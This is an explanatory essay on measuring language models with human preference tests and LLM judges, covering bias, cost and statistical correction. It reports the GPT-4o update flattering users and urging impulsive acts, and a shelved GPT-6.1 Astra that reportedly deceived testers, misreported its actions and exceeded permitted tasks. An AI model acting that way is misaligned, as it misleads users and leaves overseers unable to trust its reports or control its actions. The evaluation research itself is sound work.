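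Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results seemed to show that people liked the new version. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results from users and decided to launch.

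The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that the launch had been the wrong decision.

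Neither account gives a win rate, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the users' ratings contributed. Users may well have liked the answers, as the A/B test indicated. Someone who asks about a poor business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, and would discover the mistake only after investing in it. Users' own feedback did help to reveal the problem over the weekend, which is a fair point in defense of preference tests. It suggests that people's considered preferences are better evidence than their first reactions, which are what a side-by-side test usually records.

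Whether a preference win shows better alignment also depends on whose preferences should count. The InstructGPT team pointed out that a customer who builds a product on a model may want people to spend as long as possible using it, while those people may not want to. An answer can also affect people outside the conversation, whose preferences the test doesn't measure. When a text mainly affects a minority group, the team suggested, that group's preferences may deserve more weight than the average rater's.

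Raters may not be able to judge harm even when they try. The InstructGPT team at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. For example, toxic text would be harmful coming from a customer-service chatbot but useful to someone training a filter to detect it. The team instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

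### Do the answers show how a model behaves elsewhere?

OpenAI also tested InstructGPT for qualities that a preference between two answers might not reveal. Raters strongly preferred it to GPT-3, but the results of these other tests were mixed.

| What OpenAI tested | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Making things up in tasks such as summarising | Better: 21% of answers, compared with 41% |
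| TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat falsehoods | Better, except for the smallest model |
| Toxic language, when told to be respectful | Better: about 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| Toxic language, without that instruction | About the same |
| Toxic language, when told to be toxic | Much worse |
| Social bias | No better |
| Reading comprehension and translation | Worse on several tests |

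In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters' preferences and truthfulness mostly improved together, so the preference result was some evidence of a more truthful model. The size of the gain in truthfulness is less clear. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, while the results section describes the improvement as small but significant.

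A preference win does not always show that a model is better aligned. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of its own size. On toxicity, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3, about equal to it or much worse, depending on the instructions. A preference test on ordinary customer prompts would show little of these differences.

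The benchmark results are perhaps the clearest evidence that a preference test can miss a real change. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in more of the general text it had first trained the model on, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on those three. Raters liked the versions with and without this extra text about equally, even though they differed in abilities that some users would need.

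Choosing a model only by its safety results can also go wrong. In OpenAI's toxicity test of three large models, the one trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but raters liked its outputs least. OpenAI suggested that the model might have produced very short or broken text.

Rare failures also have little or no effect on a win rate. If a new model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, a test with 805 prompts, as in AlpacaFarm, has a 45% chance of containing no such answer. If one does appear and the model loses that comparison, its win rate falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

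The gap is wider for agents, which act on a user's behalf over many steps. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report did not specify which ones.

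The model had also become better at some of what users want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that it completed complex tasks more successfully and was less likely to stop before finishing. The press reports don't include any preference results, so we can only guess whether raters would have chosen it. But a rater who sees only two finished pieces of work and each model's description of how it did the job can't tell whether the descriptions are true or whether a model used a service without permission. To check, the rater would need a record of every action and enough time to read it.

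### How far do the remedies go?

Defenders of preference tests can accept most of these findings but argue that they only count against hurried tests with untrained raters. They recommend using expert raters, giving them time to check facts, asking separate questions about accuracy and harm, and using other measures alongside preference. Each of these changes helps but makes evaluation more expensive.

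Hiring more capable raters isn't always enough. Wen and colleagues hired 45 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then removed 10 who had very low accuracy or habitually agreed with the model. The remaining 35 still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers about passages. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so judging both answers in a pair costs $3 to $6. Detecting a preference margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 decisive judgments, which would cost about $3,150 to $6,300 at those rates, compared with $316 at AlpacaFarm's crowd prices.

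Giving raters more time addresses the problem more directly. Groups of three to five people produced the answer key for the passages without a time limit, so people can find the right answers. However, those groups didn't have a model arguing for a wrong answer. If a rater earns $25 an hour and spends ten minutes checking each of the two answers, a comparison costs $8.33 and the full test about $8,760.

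A laboratory could save money by checking facts in only 200 pairs, which would cost about $1,670. If about a fifth of answers contain errors, this check has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points between the models' error rates. It would probably detect a fall from 41% to 21%, which is how much InstructGPT's rate of making things up improved, but would usually miss a rise from 20% to 25%.

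Asking separately about accuracy and harm makes it easier to see why a model won, but it can cost more. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, overall scores cost £0.30 per pair and marking errors cost £0.60. Raters' answers to these questions also partly depend on their general impression. They were more likely to report factual errors and contradictions in an answer when the researchers showed it with the wrong prompt, even though a mismatched prompt creates neither. Raters' overall scores followed the errors more closely when the same people had checked for errors, so asking about accuracy before preference may help. The test would then measure what people prefer after checking, which is closer to the informed choice in the original argument but further from what an ordinary user would pick.

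Rare faults are hard to measure even when raters answer a separate question about each one. In the InstructGPT evaluation, most of the faults raters could mark were too rare to show a significant difference between models, and HUMAINE's many ties on trust and safety may have a similar cause. Researchers need about 3,100 answers from each model to distinguish a fault rate of 1% from one of 2% with 90% power. Prompts designed to provoke the fault make it more common, so fewer answers are enough. A specialised test is therefore usually a cheaper way to find a rare fault than a longer questionnaire on ordinary prompts.

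Treating preference as one measure among several is the most convincing reply, because it doesn't require raters to notice everything. But it also requires a rule for what to do when the measures disagree. OpenAI already used several kinds of test in April 2025, but still launched the GPT-4o update because none of its launch tests covered sycophancy and because it gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts. Automated tests are cheap to repeat, but someone has to anticipate a failure to build a test for it. Hands-on testing can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, but it takes experts' time and may produce only a feeling that something is wrong.

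After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and consider letting volunteers try some models before launch. It also promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch even when A/B results look good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. Under such a rule, a laboratory uses preferences to choose among models that have passed its other tests.

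## Can a language model replace the raters?

Many laboratories cannot afford enough human comparisons to choose among checkpoints. Testing 20 checkpoints costs about $6,300 with crowd raters, while an LLM judge could make the same number of comparisons for about $250 at 2023 prices. The saving is worthwhile only if the judge usually picks the model that people would pick.

### How an LLM judge works

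A program sends the judge instructions on what makes an answer good, the user's request, and the two answers without the models' names. The instructions specify a fixed format for the verdict so that the program can read it. Judges don't always follow the instructions. When Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, ChatGPT often replied that neither answer was better, even though they had told it to choose. So they made words such as "Neither" less likely in its output, and had it fill in a form with a short explanation and a true-or-false field for whether the first answer was better.

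Many language models used as judges favour the answer in one position, so careful testers submit each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the judge picks the new model in both orders on 100 of 200 prompts, picks the old one in both orders on 70, and changes its choice with the order on 30. Counting each of those 30 as half a win gives the new model a win rate of (100 + 15) / 200 = 57.5%. Some tests use the judge's probabilities instead of its choices. If the judge gives the new model a 70% chance of being better, that counts as 0.7 of a win, and the win rate is the average of these fractions over all the prompts.

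### What AlpacaFarm found

AlpacaFarm set the precedent for using language models to judge fine-tuned models. To replace its crowd raters, Dubois and colleagues wrote 13 simulated ones, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples, and two included instructions to favour long or short answers. Dubois and colleagues wanted the simulated raters to disagree with one another about as much as people do.

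The pool of simulated raters agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and another human rater agreed with the majority 66% of the time. A thousand simulated judgments cost $12, and a thousand human ones cost $300. Dubois and colleagues also ranked 11 systems using both kinds of judgment, and the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order.

That correlation was easier to achieve because the systems covered a wide range in quality. They ranged from a base model, which people preferred to Davinci003 in 6.5% of comparisons, to GPT-4, which they preferred to Davinci003 in 69.8%. Among only the systems the researchers had trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94. Judges and people differed more in their win rates.

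| System | Simulated judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |

People ranked the PPO model slightly ahead of ChatGPT, and the judges ranked it far behind. However, the PPO row describes two models. The judges assessed one trained on simulated choices, while people assessed one trained on human choices. When people also assessed the model trained on simulated choices, they agreed with the judges that it was worse than ChatGPT, giving it a win rate of 43%, well below ChatGPT's 52.9%.

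The same 43% is evidence of a more serious failure. PPO training started from the model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations and used the simulated judges' choices, with some random errors added. When the same judges rated the results, the model's win rate rose from 36.7% to 46.8%, but when people rated them, it went from 44% to 43%. A laboratory that uses one judge for both training and testing could mistake this kind of gain for a real improvement with every new version.

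A single GPT-4 prompt was a better judge by some measures, including consistency. A single verdict differed from the majority of its own verdicts 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human raters. A model trained on its choices won 50% of comparisons judged by people, so the training produced some real improvement. But GPT-4's choices were misleading about how long to train. With human choices, the win rate rose and then fell as the researchers optimised harder against the reward model, whereas with GPT-4's choices it did not fall. Picking the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO with GPT-4's choices, contrary to the human result.

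This doesn't prove that GPT-4 fails to detect a decline, because GPT-4 supplied the training choices as well as the final verdicts. A further experiment suggests that the training choices were the cause. When Dubois and colleagues reversed 25% of the simulated choices at random, the decline appeared. Without the reversals, the win rate kept rising, even with the whole pool of judges. Inconsistent choices probably produce a worse reward model, which is easier to over-optimise. A developer who plans to train on human choices therefore can't use a perfectly consistent judge to decide when to stop training.

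### When does a biased judge beat a small panel?

A judge can disagree with people on many pairs and still pick the model they prefer, provided its errors fall evenly between the two models. For example, if people prefer the new model on 60 of 100 prompts and such a judge agrees with them on 65, it would still pick the new model overall.

| | Errors fall evenly | Errors mostly favour the old model |
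|---|---|---|
| Reversed verdicts among the new model's 60 wins | 21 | 30 |
| Reversed verdicts among the old model's 40 wins | 14 | 5 |
| Judge's win rate for the new model | 53% | 35% |

The new model's lead shrinks if the judge errs equally often whichever model people prefer, but it becomes a heavy defeat if the errors mostly favor the other model. The judge agrees with people 65% of the time in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't show whether a judge will choose the right model.

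If a language model judge's errors favor one side, more data can't remove that bias. Human verdicts vary a lot between raters and prompts, but their average moves towards the true preference as the sample grows. Suppose that people in general prefer the new model 53% of the time. At AlpacaFarm's prices, $30 buys either 100 human judgments or 2,500 from a language model. The table shows the chance that each option ranks the better-liked model first, assuming independent judgments without ties.

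| Who judges | Spending $30 | Spending $120 |
|---|---|---|
| People, without bias | 73% | 88% |
| Judge that takes 1 point from the new model's win rate | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Judge that takes 5 points from the new model's win rate | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The slightly biased judge is clearly better than the small panel. The more biased judge is wrong almost every time, and spending more on it makes it wrong even more often.

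Older automatic measures vary in how well they can replace human raters. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared such measures with human scores on 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarisers. For translation, BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference in meaning, picked the better system about as often as a human evaluation with 600 judgments per system. For summaries, bias alone led ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a reference, to pick the wrong system in about 29% of pairs, so even an unlimited number of test summaries would hardly have helped.

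Wei and Jia treated the average human score as the truth. That is reasonable for predicting what raters prefer, but raters can share a bias, such as trusting confident answers. Their figures also don't apply directly to LLM judges, which need no reference text. A developer using an LLM judge still has to know roughly how large its bias is compared with the difference being tested. Two checkpoints from the same training run may write similarly, and then much of the bias cancels. The bias is a bigger problem when a change makes answers longer or more flattering, because those features sway the judge.

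### Length

AlpacaEval, a public ranking based on AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts, uses a GPT-4 model to judge each entrant's answers against those of a fixed baseline. The ranking gives developers a reason to exploit the judge's biases, and the easiest to exploit was its bias toward longer answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by changing only the instructions to the model under test. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, has a 50% win rate against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

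Like model judges, people tend to prefer longer answers. In AlpacaFarm, human raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated judges 64%. But a judge that matches people's preferences on ordinary answers may still favor answers that developers have made longer than people would tolerate.

The correction estimates how the judge would have voted if both answers had been equally long. It models the chance that the judge prefers the new model on a given prompt as

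logistic(a + b × tanh(d / s) + c × g),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first term, a, is the new model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of that difference, and b is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth. In the last term, g is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and c allows the new model's advantage to depend on it.

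The researchers fit these quantities to the judge's recorded verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the resulting win probabilities over all prompts. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the baseline, so a and c are zero, but its answers are longer by s and b is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, which gives a win rate of 65%. Without that term, the win rate is 50%.

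The length correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the gain could be chance (p = 0.07). An older GPT-4, whose answers were much shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places in the AlpacaEval ranking.

Correcting win rates for length can create a new loophole. When Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's, the plain win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%, because the formula treated the bad answers' losses as an effect of their length. Limiting the size of b reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a smaller problem in normal use, where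 changing the length requested from a model moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The correction also removes a real advantage when an answer is longer because it contains more of what the user needs.

Studies of newer judges differ on how much answer length still matters. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including leading models of April 2026. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. That is surprisingly low, because *InspectorRAGet* (2024) analysed the same benchmark and found that answer length was strongly correlated with win rate for both GPT-4 and people. A correlation also can't show whether a judge prefers longer answers or prefers better answers that happen to be longer.

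*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a more direct test, in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three judges favoured the longer version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04 and Claude favoured the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer was truncated, all the judges usually preferred the complete answer, as they should. Developers therefore need to test their own judge, because a standard correction for length could make its bias worse.

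### Position

Early model judges strongly favoured answers in one position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this by asking GPT-3.5 each question twice to get two similar answers, then showing them to the judges in both orders. Most of the judges favoured whichever answer came first.

The size of this bias now varies widely between models. Norman and colleagues measured how far one position's share of wins was from one half, and found a gap of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. If Qwen compares two equally good models and always receives their answers in the same order, one model will win about 69% of the comparisons.

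Judging both orders removes this advantage from the average, at twice the cost. Randomising the order is cheaper and has the same effect over many prompts. Neither method makes the judge better at distinguishing the answers, and a verdict that changes with the order is no evidence of which answer is better. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict with the order on 13% of MT-Bench pairs, and on 38% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test of whether judges can recognise correct answers.

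In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order of the answers reduced three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on pairs designed to mislead them. If the method turned contradictory verdicts into ties, part of that loss may come from scoring, because the answer key always names a winner and a tie would count as wrong. Swapping is still the safer choice for calculating a win rate, where a tie counts as half a win.

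### Self-preference

A language model judge may favour its own answers or those of related models. Dubois and colleagues tested three judges on the AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives two models' length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 7.7 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 15.1 points |
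| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 2.0 points |

Claude's lead over Mistral was largest when Claude judged and smallest when Mistral did, which is consistent with self-preference. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, the lead shifted by about six or seven points in each direction. All three judges still ranked GPT-4 Turbo first, Claude second and Mistral third, but a shift of that size would easily reverse the order of two models three points apart.

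Raw comparisons like these can mislead. Mistral gave itself 13 points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, but it also gave GPT-3.5 almost ten points more, so much of the increase may come from Mistral's general tendency to rate GPT-4 Turbo lower. A good model should also rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model.

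Self-preference can disappear when researchers control for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between the scores it gave itself and those it gave others, but nearly every other judge also ranked its work among the best. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference across its ten judges, although they differed considerably from one another. Other work finds that judges favour models from their own family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that they also favour models that behave similarly.

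The usual remedy for a judge's bias toward its own model family is to use a judge from a different developer. A laboratory comparing a new model with its predecessor is already partly protected, because the bias applies to both. This protection fails if the judge is one of the two models, or if the new model was trained on the judge's verdicts, as in AlpacaFarm.

### How good are current judges?

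The case for LLM judges became widely known through MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions published in 2023. GPT-4 agreed with human experts over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This figure is much higher than AlpacaFarm's 65% partly because it leaves out the pairs that people called ties. Arena-Hard later applied LLM judging to difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena to separate strong models more clearly.

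Judges do hardly any better on MT-Bench now than they did then, but they have become much better at recognising correct answers. The table gives some of Norman and colleagues' results. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers from fields such as mathematics and coding, each labelled to show which answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
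| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 |

Chance agreement can't explain all of the large gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775, far above the figures in the table. The agreement column leaves out human ties while kappa seems to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner where people called a tie.

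Judges have not improved on MT-Bench, possibly because its human raters disagree with each other, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. JudgeBench has no such limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of its labels. Hurried raters often accept wrong answers, so this result supports using judges even where people are available. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what these judges can do.

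A judge model that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other on subjective tasks. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, the majority vote of eight judges matched the human verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) only about half the time. A small model that the researchers trained on human preferences did better.

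That result also weakens the case for panels of judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which several small judges from different families followed human ratings better than one large judge, but a panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Eight judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges under the formula for correlated raters, and combining their verdicts does not reduce a bias that all eight share.

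AlpacaFarm's judges included GPT-4, which was much stronger than the small models under test. But the developer of the strongest available model has to use either a weaker judge or the model itself. A judge that can't solve a problem may be as easy to persuade as a person who can't. JudgeBench's 350 pairs don't test judges on answers from models more capable than they are.

### Can another team repeat a machine judgment?

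A language model's judgment should be easier to repeat than a human one. Researchers can publish the judge's prompt, the answers and every verdict, and nobody has to recruit raters again. AlpacaEval uses fixed prompts and, as *RainbowPO* (2024) describes, stores the judge's verdicts by default. Another team can use the stored verdicts to check a published win rate, but it has to run the judge again to test a new model.

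The model used as a judge is often no longer available. AlpacaEval's standard judge in 2024 was gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI shut it off on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The old ranking remains, but nobody can use OpenAI's service to add a new model to it under the same conditions.

Users may also not notice when a service replaces the model they use as a judge. In *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, Make told users of its automation service that requests to the retired model would go to GPT-4.1, though the menu might still display the old name. Microsoft had planned to upgrade the same model on its cloud service to a version of GPT-4o, starting in March 2025 at the earliest, according to its *model retirements*. A team that relied on the displayed name could mistake a change of judge for an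 improvement in its own model.

A newer judge model isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases. Of the steps from one model to the next, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 brought a robust gain.

Silent changes may be less common than these examples suggest. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 commercial judges score the same 12 essays at the start and end of its data collection, and in between. It did this because several model names could point to different versions over time. It rejected the hypothesis of silent drift, but a check within one study can't rule out changes over a year or more.

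An unchanged judge can also give different verdicts on repeated runs. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one. High repeatability does not guarantee accuracy. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability but had the largest position bias of the 21 judges.

The best protection is a judge model that the laboratory can download, keep and run unchanged years later. A laboratory that prefers a commercial judge can keep a fixed set of answers and test every new version on it before relying on the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends such a test for judges that give scores. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the laboratory can adjust for the shift. If the ranking of the answers has changed, it has to rescore the old answers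 with the new judge. If the new judge no longer separates good answers from bad ones, the laboratory shouldn't use it. For side-by-side tests, the fixed set would consist of saved pairs of answers, preferably with human verdicts, so that the laboratory can check whether the old and new judges differ and which is closer to people's preferences.

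## Can a few human judgments correct a cheap judge?

A few human judgments can correct an LLM judge if they cover a random sample of the pairs it judged. At AlpacaFarm's prices, an LLM judge costs about 4% as much as crowd raters, but collecting more of its verdicts doesn't remove a bias towards one model. To correct for that bias, a laboratory can compare a model's win rate on the sample according to the judge with its win rate according to people, then adjust the judge's overall figure by the difference.

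### The correction, step by step

Suppose that a laboratory has answers from a new model and its predecessor to 5,000 prompts.

1. The judge compares all 5,000 pairs and gives the new model a win rate of 58%.
2. The laboratory draws 500 of the pairs at random, and people give the new model 53% on them.
3. On the same 500 pairs the judge gives it 57%, so the average human-minus-judge gap is −4 percentage points.
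4. Adding the gap to the judge's overall figure gives 58 − 4 = 54%.

If J is the judge's win rate on all the pairs, and H and S are the human and judge win rates on the sample, then

corrected win rate = J + (H − S).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the laboratory repeated the sampling many times. In a random sample, S equals J on average, so the two cancel and leave H. This holds even if the judge is poor. A judge that always picks the longer answer does so both in the sample and elsewhere, so the subtraction removes the effect.

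A bad judge makes the estimate noisier. Suppose that there are no ties and that people and the judge each pick the two models equally often. The gap between the human's and the judge's verdicts on a single pair is zero when they agree and plus or minus one when they don't, so its variance equals the rate of disagreement. The variance of a human verdict is 0.25. If the judge agrees with people 65% of the time, the variance of the gap is 0.35, and the laboratory would get a more precise answer by using the human verdicts alone. This version of the correction helps only when agreement exceeds 75%.

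The remedy is to give the judge a weight, w:

weighted win rate = H − w(S − J).

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human verdicts. In the example, a weight of 0.3 gives 53 + 0.3 = 53.3%. Write h and j for the human and judge verdicts on one pair. When judge verdicts are plentiful, the variance per human judgment is

Var(h) − 2w Cov(h, j) + w² Var(j).

If h is the human verdict and j is the judge's, the variance of h − wj is smallest when w = Cov(h, j) / Var(j). It then equals (1 − ρ²) Var(h), where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The number of human judgments needed for a given precision is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − ρ².

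Laboratories have to estimate the best weight from the same human judgments, which reintroduces a little bias. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, show that this bias shrinks as 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n. With hundreds of judgments, the bias is negligible.

### How many judgments does it save?

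With balanced verdicts and no ties, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. If a verdict for the new model counts as +1 and one for the old model as −1, the product of the human and judge verdicts is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. ρ is the average of this product, so at 80% agreement it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table applies this formula to the 1,051 decisive judgments needed to detect a preference margin of 0.05.

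| Agreement with people | ρ | Human judgments saved | Human judgments still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 9% | 956 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% | 788 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% | 673 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | 378 |

Savings depend on the square of the correlation (ρ) between the judge's verdicts and people's, so they are small for judges with ordinary agreement rates. Agreement can also mislead when one model usually wins, so laboratories should calculate ρ itself. In the data for *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), people preferred a version of GPT-4 in 76% of 5,360 comparisons, and the LLM judge agreed with people on 68% of verdicts across the dataset. A judge that always picked GPT-4 would agree with people on 76% of those 5,360 comparisons but save nothing, because a verdict that never changes cannot correlate with people's verdicts.

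Disagreement among raters also limits the savings. Chaganty and colleagues separate the variance of human verdicts into real differences between items and noise from differences between raters, and a judge can predict only the first part. We estimated earlier that two InstructGPT raters' verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of about 0.46, so even a judge that predicted exactly what share of people would choose each answer could save only about 46% of the human judgments.

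The judge also can't correct for raters' individual habits. If 10 raters each give 100 judgments, with the within-rater correlation of 0.02 used earlier, a judge that would cut the variance by 36% with independent verdicts cuts it by only 12%. Most of the variance comes from having so few raters, so hiring more raters would help more than improving the judge.

### How many judge verdicts does it take?

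The factor 1 − ρ² assumes an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. If the judge sees only the pairs that people have judged, S and J are identical and the correction does nothing. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for the cases in between. If a test with people alone needs n* judgments and the judge scores N pairs, the number of human judgments becomes

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N).

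In one of Kim's examples, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. People then have to judge 65 items if the judge scores 2,000, and about 92 if it scores 400. They have to judge at least 60 no matter how many the judge scores.

At AlpacaFarm's prices, a thousand verdicts cost $12 from the judge and $300 from people. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the cheapest mixture is about 2,900 judge verdicts and 774 human ones, which costs $267, compared with $315 for human verdicts alone. If the judge agrees only 65% of the time, no mixture is cheaper than human verdicts alone.

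The method saves more money when the judges are experts. At $100 a comparison, needing 36% fewer than 1,051 judgments saves about $37,800. But the laboratory then needs thousands of extra prompts of the same kind and has to run both models on all of them, which may be impractical if each task would take a professional a day.

### What have experiments found?

Chaganty and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use this method on language systems. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and of answers to questions, and used older automatic measures such as ROUGE as the judge. The method cut costs by only 7 to 13%. They also proved that no unbiased method using the same measure and the same kind of human judgments can guarantee a lower variance, so a better formula wouldn't have helped much.

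Having raters correct a summary instead of scoring it, and counting their edits, did help. Rater noise relative to real differences fell to about a third. But each judgment cost about $0.40 instead of $0.15, and the number of edits doesn't quite measure overall quality.

LLM judges have done somewhat better. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) took 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, pretended that only a few hundred were available, and used GPT-4o mini's verdicts on the rest. This made the human votes as informative as a sample 20 to 25% larger, or up to 35% larger with other judges. A 25% gain reduces the number of human votes needed by 20%, since 1/1.25 = 0.8.

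Zhou, Song and Zanette's *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) comes closest to a test of one model against another, because it estimated win rates for separate pairs of models. It covered 121 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 14 on MT-Bench, each with over 100 human verdicts. Some of its judges were small reward models, which the researchers also fine-tuned on existing human votes. They left out all votes on the model they were about to test, so the results show what a laboratory could expect with a new model.

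| Judge | Saving on Chatbot Arena | Saving on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Zhou and colleagues checked the theory by repeating each evaluation 1,000 times on resampled data. The error fell by almost exactly as much as ρ² predicted, and it approached zero as the number of human verdicts grew. The same judges used alone had large errors that didn't go away.

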